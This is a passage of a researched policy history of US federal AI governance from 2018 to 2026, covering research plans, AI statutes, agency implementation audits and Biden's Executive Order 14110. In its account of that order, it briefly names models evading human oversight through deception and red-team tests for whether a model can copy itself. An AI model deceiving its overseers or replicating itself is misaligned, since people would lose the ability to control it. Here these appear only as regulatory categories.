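The research plan is the clearest inheritance from 2016. In August 2018 the administration told the Select Committee to update it, and in September the committee asked the public whether the seven strategies needed revision or replacement. It received nearly 50 responses from researchers, professional societies, civil society groups and others, and federal agencies did their own reviews. Nobody asked the committee to remove a strategy. Many respondents wanted the government to work more closely with industry, so the committee added an eighth strategy on public-private partnerships.

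The committee published the result in June 2019. It left the 2016 text almost unchanged and added a shaded box of new material at the start of each of the seven original strategies. The Trump administration therefore republished the Obama administration's section on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", meaning research on keeping very capable AI in line with human goals. The committee warned that some of the old details might be out of date.

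The boxes also list research that agencies had begun since 2016. For example, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had announced AI Next, a multiyear campaign that included work on making AI systems more robust and better at common-sense reasoning. AI Next came after the first plan, but DARPA might well have pursued it without that plan. In the covering letter, Kratsios wrote that the new plan set expectations for the government's research as a whole and did not define specific agendas for agencies.

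The Biden administration revised the plan more thoroughly. In the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), the Select Committee judged the eight strategies "broadly" valid, rewrote much of the material under them and added a ninth, on international collaboration. Ten of the writing team's 27 members came from NIST and none came from OSTP, so the people who kept the plan going mostly worked in agencies that a change of president disrupts less.

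The table follows each strategy to May 2026. The second Trump administration has not published a new plan, so the last column shows the categories the administration used to describe its AI research in an annual report to Congress, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

| Strategy | Emphasis added in 2019 | Emphasis added in 2023 | Categories in 2026 |
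|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Fundamental work, including work beyond machine learning | "Responsible" research; risks of generative AI | Kept, as "targeted, high-impact" investment |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | The future of work | Misuse of AI by people | Kept, to raise productivity |
| 3. Ethical, legal and social implications | Restated | Equity, privacy and accountability | No category |
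| 4. Safety and security | Robust and trustworthy systems | Testing; protection from cyberattack | "Security and resilience" |
| 5. Shared data and testing environments | Wider access to data | Large shared computing resources | Kept, with open-weight models (ones anyone can download) |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Technical standards | Auditing and monitoring | Kept, under American leadership |
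| 7. Research workforce | People who work alongside AI | Regional expertise; the federal AI workforce | Covered under education, outside the AI list |
| 8. Public-private partnerships | New | More diverse partners | Kept |
| 9. International collaboration | None | New | Part of partnerships, if it serves American interests |

Some of the wording also survived. The 2023 plan lists "perception, representation, learning, and reasoning" as the basic capabilities to advance, and the 2026 report has the same list with "planning" added. However, the 2026 report refers to American dominance instead of responsible innovation.

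The ethics strategy was cut back most. It has no category of its own, although the section on human-AI collaboration briefly mentions reducing the risks of AI. The word "safety" has gone from its heading, but the research under that heading includes the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, which means work on seeing why a system does what it does and on keeping it under control. A researcher who had worked on the 2016 safety strategy could probably still get a grant for much the same project. The report gives no separate figure for such work within the $2.8 billion that the administration requested for AI research in fiscal 2026.

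In April 2025 the federal computing research programme, NITRD, set out to replace the previous administration's plan and asked the public how it could be "rewritten" to secure American dominance. The notice, National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed Faisal D'Souza, a member of the 2023 writing team, as its contact. NITRD said the new plan would give attention to "areas that industry is unlikely to address", a phrase also used in the 2016 plan. The long list of possible subjects included security, reliability and hardware "beyond deep learning", but not ethics.

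NITRD posted the responses that June, in *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). In July the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) again promised a new research plan, but the administration had apparently not published it by early December 2026. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found in August that the government had completed seven of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. The review covers research computing and testing facilities but doesn't mention the research plan.

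Meanwhile officials have been steering research by other means. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that AI and quantum computing headed the budget priorities that OMB and OSTP sent to agencies in September 2025. In August 2026 OSTP issued the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires. Strategies for particular technologies are to follow, and The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* concluded that an AI plan was still to come. Nobody seems to have revoked the 2023 plan, and its categories still organize the annual report to Congress, but that report cites the Action Plan as the guide to AI research.

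### Consensus or relabelling

Supporters of the 2019 plan could cite unusually broad agreement. The Center for Data Innovation's *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (2019) welcomed the plan and praised its new strategy on partnerships. *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), from EPIC, a privacy group with different concerns, highlighted the strategies on ethics, safety and standards. Two administrations that disagreed about a great deal had the same list of strategies reviewed and kept all of it, and a third kept most of it as headings.

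This agreement was easy to reach, however, because it is hard to object to long-term research or better benchmarks, and the plan didn't make anyone choose between them. Many of those who answered the committee's request worked in the field the plan proposed to fund, and the agencies were reviewing a document their own staff had helped to write. The Select Committee also confined the 2019 plan to research and left out recommendations on regulation, where agreement would have been harder to find. The plan is good evidence of a consensus that the government should pay for AI research, including some research on safety, but not of a consensus on what to do with the results.

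Al Naqvi and Mani Janakiram take a harsher view in *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, a chapter of their book *At the Speed of Irrelevance*. They argue that the American AI plan was essentially Obama's, since seven of eight strategies were carried over. They also accuse OSTP of making sure Trump didn't find out what Obama had done, so that Trump could claim to be first.

Naqvi and Janakiram are right about the content, but the 2019 plan is open about its origins. Its title calls it an update, and its introduction describes the 2016 work as "prescient". Government scientists also credited the 2016 plan in NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, which describes the 2019 plan as building on it. In *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a notice for computing researchers, Wright (2019) wrote that the earlier plan had "laid a critical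 foundation". Naqvi and Janakiram infer what OSTP told Trump from his public boasts, which he might have made whatever OSTP told him.

Their complaint fits the administration's publicity much better. The 2018 fact sheet makes two "first in history" claims that bear on 2016. One is that Trump's National Security Strategy was the first to single out AI's importance for the American military. That may be true, but Obama's last such strategy dates from February 2015, more than a year before the workshops. The other is that Trump's fiscal 2019 budget request was the first to make AI and autonomous systems administration research priorities. That may also be true, but Obama sent Congress his last budget request in February 2016, eight months before his administration published its AI recommendations, so none of his budget requests could follow them.

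The fact sheet also credits the Trump administration with giving priority to AI research, citing growth of over 40% in unclassified spending since 2015. The Obama administration had reported about $1.1 billion, so spending would have risen to more than $1.5 billion. But this period includes all of fiscal 2016 and the first months of fiscal 2017, when Obama was still president.

The claim had grown by February 2020, when OSTP's report on the first year of the initiative said that Trump "made history" in 2017 as the first president to name AI as a research priority. The documents of October 2016 are a far better counterexample to this than the White House announcement of May 2016 that Naqvi and Janakiram cite, which was mainly about workshops. Recommendation 13 asked the government to give priority to basic AI research, and a whole plan for that research came out with it. OSTP's claim is true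 only if "priority" means a line in the annual budget guidance. Kratsios, who co-signed the introduction to the 2020 report, knew the history. Eight months earlier he had signed the letter at the front of the 2019 research plan, which says that the plan's first seven strategies "continue from the 2016 Plan".

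## 2018–2022: New laws and what agencies carried out

Between 2018 and 2022 Congress wrote some of the ideas from 2016 into statute, so that they no longer depended on an executive order.

Congressional interest in AI grew quickly. Omaar (2022), in *U.S. AI Policy Report Card*, counted one AI bill in 2015 and 130 in 2021. Few became law on their own. Most AI provisions that passed were part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, so members attach measures to it that might otherwise never get a vote.

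| Measure | Bill that carried it | What it created | Closest match from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Defense bill for fiscal 2019 | A temporary commission on AI and national security | Recommendation 11 |
| AI in Government Act | Spending bill for fiscal 2021 | A centre of AI expertise for agencies; duties for OMB and the government's personnel office | Recommendations 3, 6 and 16 |
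| National AI Initiative Act | Defense bill for fiscal 2021 | A White House AI office, an advisory committee and a task force on shared computing | Recommendations 10, 13 and 14; the research plan |

### What the three measures did

The National Security Commission on AI had 15 members and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Three other members, Eric Horvitz, Jason Matheny and Andrew Moore, had spoken at the Carnegie Mellon workshop in June 2016, though this doesn't show that the commission took its ideas from the workshops. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission focused far more on rivalry with China than the workshops had, and called for large increases in research spending. It closed later that year.

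The defense bill that created the commission also contained a legal definition of AI. The definition covers, among other things, any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could describe a lot of ordinary software. It later caused trouble when agencies had to list their AI systems.

The AI in Government Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI. It required OMB to issue a memorandum on how agencies should buy and use AI, including how to avoid unlawful discrimination, and to update it every two years for ten years. Agencies then had to publish plans for following the memorandum. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal jobs, had to create or update a job category for AI work, estimate how many AI staff each agency had, and forecast how many it would need. Most of these duties came with a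 named office and a deadline, whereas only Recommendation 15 had both in 2016.

The act also required the General Services Administration to create an AI Center of Excellence. The agency had already created one in 2019, so the act gave it a legal basis.

Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill that Trump had vetoed over other provisions. The act made Trump's own AI initiative permanent and set up a National AI Initiative Office in the White House to coordinate agencies. It also called for a study of AI's effects on the workforce and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023.

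Two of its provisions are closely related to the central parts of the 2016 work. One requires an interagency committee to produce a strategic plan for AI and update it at least every three years, which successive administrations had previously done by habit. The last plan came out in May 2023, so the next was due by May 2026 and is overdue. The other provision created the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that began work in April 2022. Its duties include advising on progress toward artificial general intelligence. This is the closest any statute comes to Recommendation 10, but as in 2016, nobody has instructions for what to do if that progress is fast.

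None of this regulates AI companies. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, described the federal AI laws of this period as covering "basic study and coordination". Congress had enacted the least contentious part of the 2016 report.

### The National AI Research Resource

The 2016 research plan recommended shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI. Trump's 2019 order widened the aim to include computing. By 2020 university researchers lacked computing power more than data, because training a leading model took more of it than most universities could afford. That year two Stanford professors, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, called for a "national research cloud", and the National Security Commission backed a similar idea.

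The National AI Initiative Act created a task force to design such a resource, but not the resource itself. In January 2023 the task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, that would give researchers access to computing, data and software. It would cost $2.6 billion over six years, mostly for computing and data. Congress did not provide the money, but Biden's 2023 executive order required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot.

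The pilot opened in January 2024 with help from companies including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, and was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). It continued after both that date and the end of Biden's order. In 2025, under Trump, NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, which it called a first step from the pilot to a lasting national programme. In September 2026 it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF reported that the pilot had by then supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners.

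The award to San Diego is worth $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), writing for the supercomputer centre. It isn't comparable to the full $2.6 billion because it pays only for running the resource, which involves coordinating the suppliers, maintaining the portal through which researchers get access, and training users. The computing must come from other federal programmes and from companies, which can presumably stop offering it. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish the NAIRR formally, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, but as of late 2026 no statute obliges a future administration to keep the resource going.

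The NAIRR's link to the 2016 plan is reasonably clear, since later research plans kept that plan's strategy on shared data and extended it to computing. But universities would probably have asked for something like the NAIRR even without the 2016 plan, because computing was becoming more expensive.

### Executive Order 13960

On December 3, 2020, a month after losing the election, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government". It set nine principles for AI in civilian agencies. Among other things, the systems had to be lawful, accurate, secure and understandable, and agencies had to monitor them regularly and be accountable for them.

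Recommendation 16 had asked agencies to take extra care with AI that affects individuals. The order replaced this general advice with a procedure:

1. Each agency lists its current and planned uses of AI, and repeats the exercise every year.
2. It checks the uses already in operation against the nine principles.
3. It draws up a plan to fix or retire any system that falls short, and a responsible official approves the plan.
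4. It shares the list with other agencies and publishes it.

The rest of the order depends on the list, since an agency can't check a system it doesn't know it has. The order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators. It also left out AI research, sensitive uses, and AI built into common commercial products. The Chief Information Officers Council, a committee of agencies' technology heads, wrote the instructions and told agencies to post their lists by March 2022.

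The order also required the General Services Administration to bring in AI experts from companies and universities through an existing fellowship program, and OPM to find out how staff exchanges could spread AI expertise among agencies. Both requirements resemble Recommendation 6.

### What outsiders could verify

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a Stanford study, examined whether agencies had carried out Trump's two AI orders and the AI in Government Act. Its findings first appeared in a December 2022 white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*.

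They searched the three texts line by line for instructions that some part of government "shall" do something. They assessed 45 of these and left out one whose deadline had not yet passed. Mostly in October and November 2022, they looked for public evidence that each instruction had been carried out, such as a published report or an official notice. Some instructions had a deadline, some had none, and some described continuing work with no particular product. Where the wording was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

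| Source of the requirements | Number | Carried out | Could not be confirmed | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

These counts are based on the paper's percentages. The number carried out is given as 11 in the text, but only 12 matches the paper's figure of 27% and brings the total to 45. The "implemented" and "not implemented" headings are also swapped in the summary table. The abstract's statement that "fewer than 40 percent" of the requirements could be verified is true but makes the result sound better than it was.

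The government had a worse record of carrying out the AI in Government Act than either executive order. A statute is the strongest of these instruments because it is hard to repeal, but nothing in this one made an office act on time. The Act's record also covers only six requirements, and the failures were connected, because agencies could not publish plans for following an OMB memorandum that OMB had not written.

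Some of the work that counted as done was very late. The 2019 order called for a report on how federally funded AI researchers could use commercial cloud computing, and officials delivered it about 16 months after the deadline. OMB's guidance on regulating AI was about as late.

That guidance required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans showing what authority they had over AI and what rules they were considering. Lawrence and colleagues looked for plans from 41 agencies and found five. The health department's plan was thorough, identifying 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions. The Energy Department's plan had "None" in every section. The Transportation Department, which regulates aircraft and car safety, had not published a plan, although Recommendation 9 had singled it out in 2016.

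However, 41 was an estimate. The order applied only to agencies that the Select Committee on AI had designated, and the researchers got no answer when they asked a committee member which ones.

The researchers had similar difficulty with the inventories of AI uses. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might have covered, 168 had no published inventory, though many of these may have had no AI. The researchers therefore also looked at 49 that an earlier survey had found to be using or testing machine learning, and 23 of those (47%) had no published inventory. The second finding is stronger because these agencies had AI uses to report, or at least had some a few years earlier.

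The published lists were also uneven. NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, accounted for 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 uses. Homeland Security's list omitted the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses for travellers entering and leaving the country, even though the border agency had a public website about it. Departments may have found it easier to list wildlife and weather models than a system that people object to. But the definition of AI was broad, the exemptions were vague, and nobody had told departments how to report for the agencies beneath them, so carelessness could also explain the gap.

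### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, could ask agencies for documents that the Stanford researchers couldn't see. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies and gives a rather better picture of whether they had made inventories. Twenty had sent OMB inventories listing a total of 1,241 uses of AI, and the other three reported none.

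The inventories had gaps and errors. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. Nine agencies included a total of 277 research projects, which the instructions had told them to leave out. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they weren't AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed the stage of some systems as "FDA approved," which was not one of the options. Agencies gave no stage for 346 entries, more than a quarter of the total, so readers could not tell whether those systems were in use.

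The GAO and Stanford findings on the inventories can both be right, because GAO counted what large agencies had sent to OMB, while Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford counted what they could find on the web from a much wider group of agencies. For example, Lawrence and colleagues found 45 uses in the Energy Department's public inventory, a number they thought implausibly low, while GAO found that the department had reported 117 to OMB.

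GAO's access also revealed a mistake that anyone relying on public documents could have made. The Stanford researchers counted OPM's plan for the new AI job category, due in May 2021, among the requirements not carried out, although OPM had sent it to Congress in December 2021. They had counted several other late reports as done.

How much this matters depends on the 26 requirements the study couldn't confirm. The true share completed is presumably somewhere between 27%, if agencies carried out none of them, and 84%, if they carried out all of them. The study can't narrow that range much. Many of the 26 required agencies to take part in something or give it priority, which might leave no public trace even when an agency obeyed.

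This objection is much weaker against the findings on inventories and regulatory plans, because agencies were required to publish these, and an internal document would not have met that requirement. Lawrence and colleagues may have missed a few documents, but a list that researchers can't find after four kinds of search is of little use to the public.

GAO also established which agencies had to publish regulatory plans. OSTP said it had designated 14 of the 23 agencies, but it had not told them. Its officials assumed that any agency with a member on the Select Committee would know, but some didn't. Of the five agencies whose plans the Stanford researchers had found, only three (Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs) were among the 14. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Agency for International Development had published plans without being designated.

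### Why agencies fell short, and what moved them

Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of technical staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. OSTP's undisclosed list supports their point about vague instructions. The researchers also allow for other explanations, including that agencies put less effort into policies they don't expect to last. Officials who received an order from a defeated president in December 2020 had good reason to wait and see whether it would survive. The study also can't show that AI policy fares worse than other federal policy, because few comparable studies exist.

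Some of the failures seem to stem more from disagreement than from inability. OPM officials told GAO that a single job category for AI was a poor fit because people in many occupations now do AI work. They may well have been right, but Congress had told OPM to create or update one. OSTP rejected GAO's recommendation that it send agencies the list of those required to comply. An April 2026 copy of GAO's online tracker still listed both matters as open, but the notes on them dated from mid-2024, so either office may have acted since.

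The law required OMB to issue a memorandum on buying and using AI by September 2021, but OMB did not publish a draft until November 2023, days after Biden signed his own AI order. By May 2024 it had met most of the requirement. With a president's interest, OMB did in a few months what it had not done in almost three years under the statute alone. Likewise, a later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, found that by June 2024 agencies had carried out all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it selected from Biden's order. The statute still mattered in 2025, when it kept OMB from simply cancelling the memorandum.

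Publicity may also have helped. After the Stanford white paper came out, at least eight agencies, including Transportation, Treasury and the Small Business Administration, posted an inventory or an explanation. The same month, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act as part of another defense bill. The act made the annual inventories a legal requirement, so they no longer depended on Trump's order.

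The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's report on a GAO audit. It published its first in March 2026, more than three years after the date FedScoop gives for the law. The agency had earlier reported that it had no AI to list, and the seven uses in its first inventory were still at an early stage, so the delay probably did the public little harm.

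According to Digital Government Hub (2026), which summarizes a Brookings study, 41 agencies publicly reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, about five times the 2023 total. Agencies certainly use more AI than they did, but they have also had more practice reporting it, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

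## 2021–2024: The first federal rules for frontier models

In October 2023, Biden imposed a duty on the companies that build frontier models, which none of the laws and orders of 2019 to 2021 had done. For most of his first two years, his administration had been more concerned with how automated decisions affect individuals.

### Before ChatGPT

In October 2021 OSTP announced that it would set out the rights that new technologies ought to respect, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022). A year later the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Its five principles are that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, privacy, notice and an explanation when a system makes a decision about them, and the option of turning to a human instead of the system.

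According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'*, the principles apply to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whether a company or a government runs them. Recommendation 16 had asked for similar care in 2016, but only from federal agencies. The National Law Review reported that OSTP also wanted developers to test systems rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards.

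The Blueprint was a nonbinding white paper. The White House suggested that policymakers could write it into law, that workers could cite it when asking for better working conditions, and that parents could use it as a list of questions for school administrators. The law firm Akin Gump thought it was unlikely to lead to enforceable rules but might influence what agencies did later.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had required, came out three months after the Blueprint. It is for any organization that builds or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (decide who is responsible for AI risks), *map* (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), *measure* (test for those harms) and *manage* (decide which risks to deal with first, and how). The framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, but it may still have had more practical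 influence than the Blueprint. Box writes in *The Road Ahead for U.S. Policy on Artificial Intelligence* that large American technology firms were starting to benchmark themselves against it and that other countries used it as a reference for their own versions.

### ChatGPT and the company commitments

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, when NIST had nearly finished the framework. In mid-2024 Brookings counted 298 bills on the use and governance of AI since January 2017, and members of Congress had introduced 183 of them after that date. This works out at about ten a month, up from fewer than two. (Omaar's much higher count for 2021 evidently rests on a broader definition.)

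The Blueprint was written for software with a particular job, such as screening tenants, whereas ChatGPT could attempt almost any written task, including some its makers did not want it to do. Box dates wide public concern about AI's risks, including the loss of human control, to ChatGPT's release. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that some of the White House meetings behind Biden's 2023 order took place before that release, so ChatGPT doesn't explain everything that followed.

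The leading companies were also becoming more secretive, as the 2016 subcommittee had feared. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, including for biological and cybersecurity risks. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), publish what their systems could and couldn't do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. More companies joined later, and Brookings found a year after the announcement that most developers of frontier models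 had signed.

The commitments had no deadlines or penalties, and the companies decided for themselves what counted as adequate testing. But the commitments were much more specific than Recommendation 12, which had asked industry in general to keep the government informed of progress.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it has little to do with frontier models. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 requirements in the order. Of these, 23 concerned safety standards, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 21 were about getting people with AI skills into government, the aim of Recommendation 6.

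The rules for companies depend on the term "dual-use foundation model". As defined in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), this is a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that has learned from broad data, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order gives three examples:

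- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, in powerful attacks on a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

Safeguards don't exempt a model, because users might get around them. The third example made a model's ability to deceive the people overseeing it part of a legal definition in 2023. This was a striking change from 2016, when the NSTC's Committee on Technology thought long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

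A company can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order also needed a test that could be applied in advance. Until the Commerce Department chose a better one, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, such as additions and multiplications. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

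Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them, along with their location and total computing power. A cluster at that threshold would need nearly 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs use only part of the maximum, and at a third of it the job would take about five weeks. The government could therefore use the reports to tell roughly who was able to train a reportable model within a month or two.

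In May 2024 the Foreign Policy Research Institute wrote that no existing model had reached the threshold. That didn't make the duty empty, because it applied to companies that intended to build such a model as well as to those that had built one. They had to give the Commerce Department three kinds of information:

1. their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
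2. who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those;
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The reporting duty gave the department no power to stop a release.

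The computing threshold was a crude measure of danger, because a company with better methods could build something dangerous with less computing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute warned that the rule might be short-lived if progress came from approaches that differ from today's machine learning. The order partly allowed for this by telling the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. The threshold also had a large practical advantage, since a company knows its computing budget before it starts. Its crudeness mattered less because it only decided who had to file a report, so a company with a harmless model faced only some paperwork.

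Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. According to Brookings, conservative critics called this an abuse of the act and said it would stifle innovation. They had a point that applying a Korean War-era law to chatbot companies was novel. But the order connected the reports to national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure, and a model that helps people make weapons is at least plausibly a defence matter.

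The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The department proposed them in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule to make the frontier-model reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

Another part of the order could have made NIST's voluntary framework of January 2023 compulsory for power companies, among others, without a vote in Congress. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The national security adviser and the director of OMB would then coordinate steps by agencies to mandate all or suitable parts of the guidelines.

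### The AI Safety Institute

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, produce a generative AI companion to its framework, and start an initiative on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Two days after Biden signed it, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that NIST would house a new US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to support this work. According to Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker, she named the institute's leaders on February 7, 2024, and announced a consortium of companies and other organizations the next day. That April, NIST published drafts of the generative AI companion and of guidance on secure software development.

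AISI also tested models. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give AISI access to major new models before and after release, and AISI would suggest how to make them safer. AISI and its British counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December.

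By the end of 2024, the government had two sources of information about frontier models. Companies had to submit reports on their own models to the Commerce Department. AISI's staff could also examine a model themselves, but they needed the company's agreement because nobody in government could require testing.

The institute's legal footing was also weak. Neither Congress nor Biden's order had created AISI, so revoking the order would not by itself close the institute, but a later commerce secretary could close it or give it other work even if the order stayed in force.

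### Inheritance or reinvention

Four of the 2016 recommendations have fairly close counterparts in this period.

| Recommendation from 2016 | Closest counterpart, 2023–2024 | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| 10. An NSTC subcommittee monitors AI and reports on milestones | The computing threshold; AISI's tests; Energy Department tools to assess what AI might soon be able to do | Crossing a threshold created a legal duty |
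| 11. The government monitors AI in other countries | Proposed reports from cloud companies on foreign training runs | Only training on American companies' computers |
| 12. Industry keeps the government informed | The 2023 commitments; reports under the Defense Production Act | Compulsory for the largest models |
| 19. Professionals build a mature field of AI safety engineering | NIST's framework and guidelines; AISI and its consortium | A government agency took on part of the task |

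Biden's order matches Recommendation 12 most closely. In 2016 the subcommittee wanted companies to warn the government when a milestone might be near, and the order similarly required a company to notify the government before training a large enough model. The order also had the Commerce Department revise its reporting threshold regularly, much as Recommendation 10 had the subcommittee revise its list of milestones as knowledge advanced. Neither the 2016 recommendations nor the order's reporting rules said how the government should respond to a warning. For example, the rules did not tell the department what to do if a company reported that its next model could help amateurs make a biological weapon.

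Progress on Recommendation 19 was more modest. The Executive Office of the President wrote in 2016 that engineering fields usually start as a craft that relies on intuition, move to a commercial stage with accepted rules of thumb, and then mature into a profession with established theory. In the same report, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon argued that the best protection against unintended outcomes was to list the bad things a system could do and write a specialized test for each. Red-teaming in 2024 followed much the same idea and was still closer to a craft than to a mature field. Companies had to start reporting test results before NIST had worked out how they should run the tests.

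There is little evidence that any of this came from the 2016 recommendations. The provisions on company reporting don't use the 2016 vocabulary of milestones and safety engineering. In its statement of principles, the order cites the Blueprint, the NIST framework and a 2023 order on racial equity, all from Biden's presidency, as steps to build on. It doesn't cite the 2016 report there, but that omission means little because the passage concerns civil rights.

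Some people involved in the 2016 work could have carried its ideas into the Biden years. Biden was vice president in 2016, and his office had a seat on the AI subcommittee. The subcommittee's co-chair came from NIST, part of the Commerce Department, which later received the main tasks on frontier models. Jason Matheny, who had asked in Pittsburgh for government benchmarks of AI progress, worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House until 2022. Dario Amodei, who had presented the cleaning-robot problems, also in Pittsburgh, ran one of the seven companies that made commitments in 2023.

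But the July 2023 commitments explain the reporting duty better. They covered red-teaming, sharing information with the government and protecting model weights, and three months later the same White House required reports on the same subjects. Both measures responded to an obvious problem, which was that a few companies were building powerful systems and the government knew little about them. This evidence suggests that the Biden administration arrived at Recommendations 10 and 12 independently.

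There is a stronger case that the standards work grew out of the 2016 recommendations. The 2016 research plan included a strategy on standards, and Trump's 2019 order also addressed them. Congress then required a framework, which Biden's order directed NIST to extend to generative AI. The connection between the 2016 plan and Trump's order is at least plausible, and the later connections are explicit.

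### How many deadlines agencies met

Stanford HAI calculated in November 2023 that 72% of the order's 150 requirements had a fixed deadline, and that 94% of those deadlines fell within a year. In the section on safety, 90% of the requirements had a fixed deadline. Stanford HAI suggested that the deadlines were short because agencies had already begun much of the work, and because officials may have wanted to finish as much as possible before an election that could bring in a president who would revoke the order.

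In January 2024 the White House said that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days (Axios, 2024). Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked this claim using the same basic approach as the earlier Stanford study of Trump's orders, and did not count the White House's own fact sheet as evidence. The researchers could confirm that agencies had fully carried out 11 of the 21 requirements due by then (52%). Another eight were in progress, and the researchers found no conclusive evidence for the remaining two. The Transportation Department, for instance, was supposed to have set up a working group on AI, but the researchers could find no details beyond the fact sheet.

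Six months after the executive order, the White House again said that agencies were meeting all their deadlines, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 6 month mark* (2024). This time, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed the completion of 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that were due and that the White House had described as complete. The researchers last updated their assessments in June 2024, so the figures don't cover deadlines in the second half of the year.

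The earlier study had confirmed only 27% of the requirements in Trump's two orders and the AI in Government Act. The improvement is real but smaller than the gap between the two figures. Many of the earlier requirements were harder to confirm because they had no deadline or definite product, while the 71% covers only tasks with deadlines that the White House had already claimed as finished.

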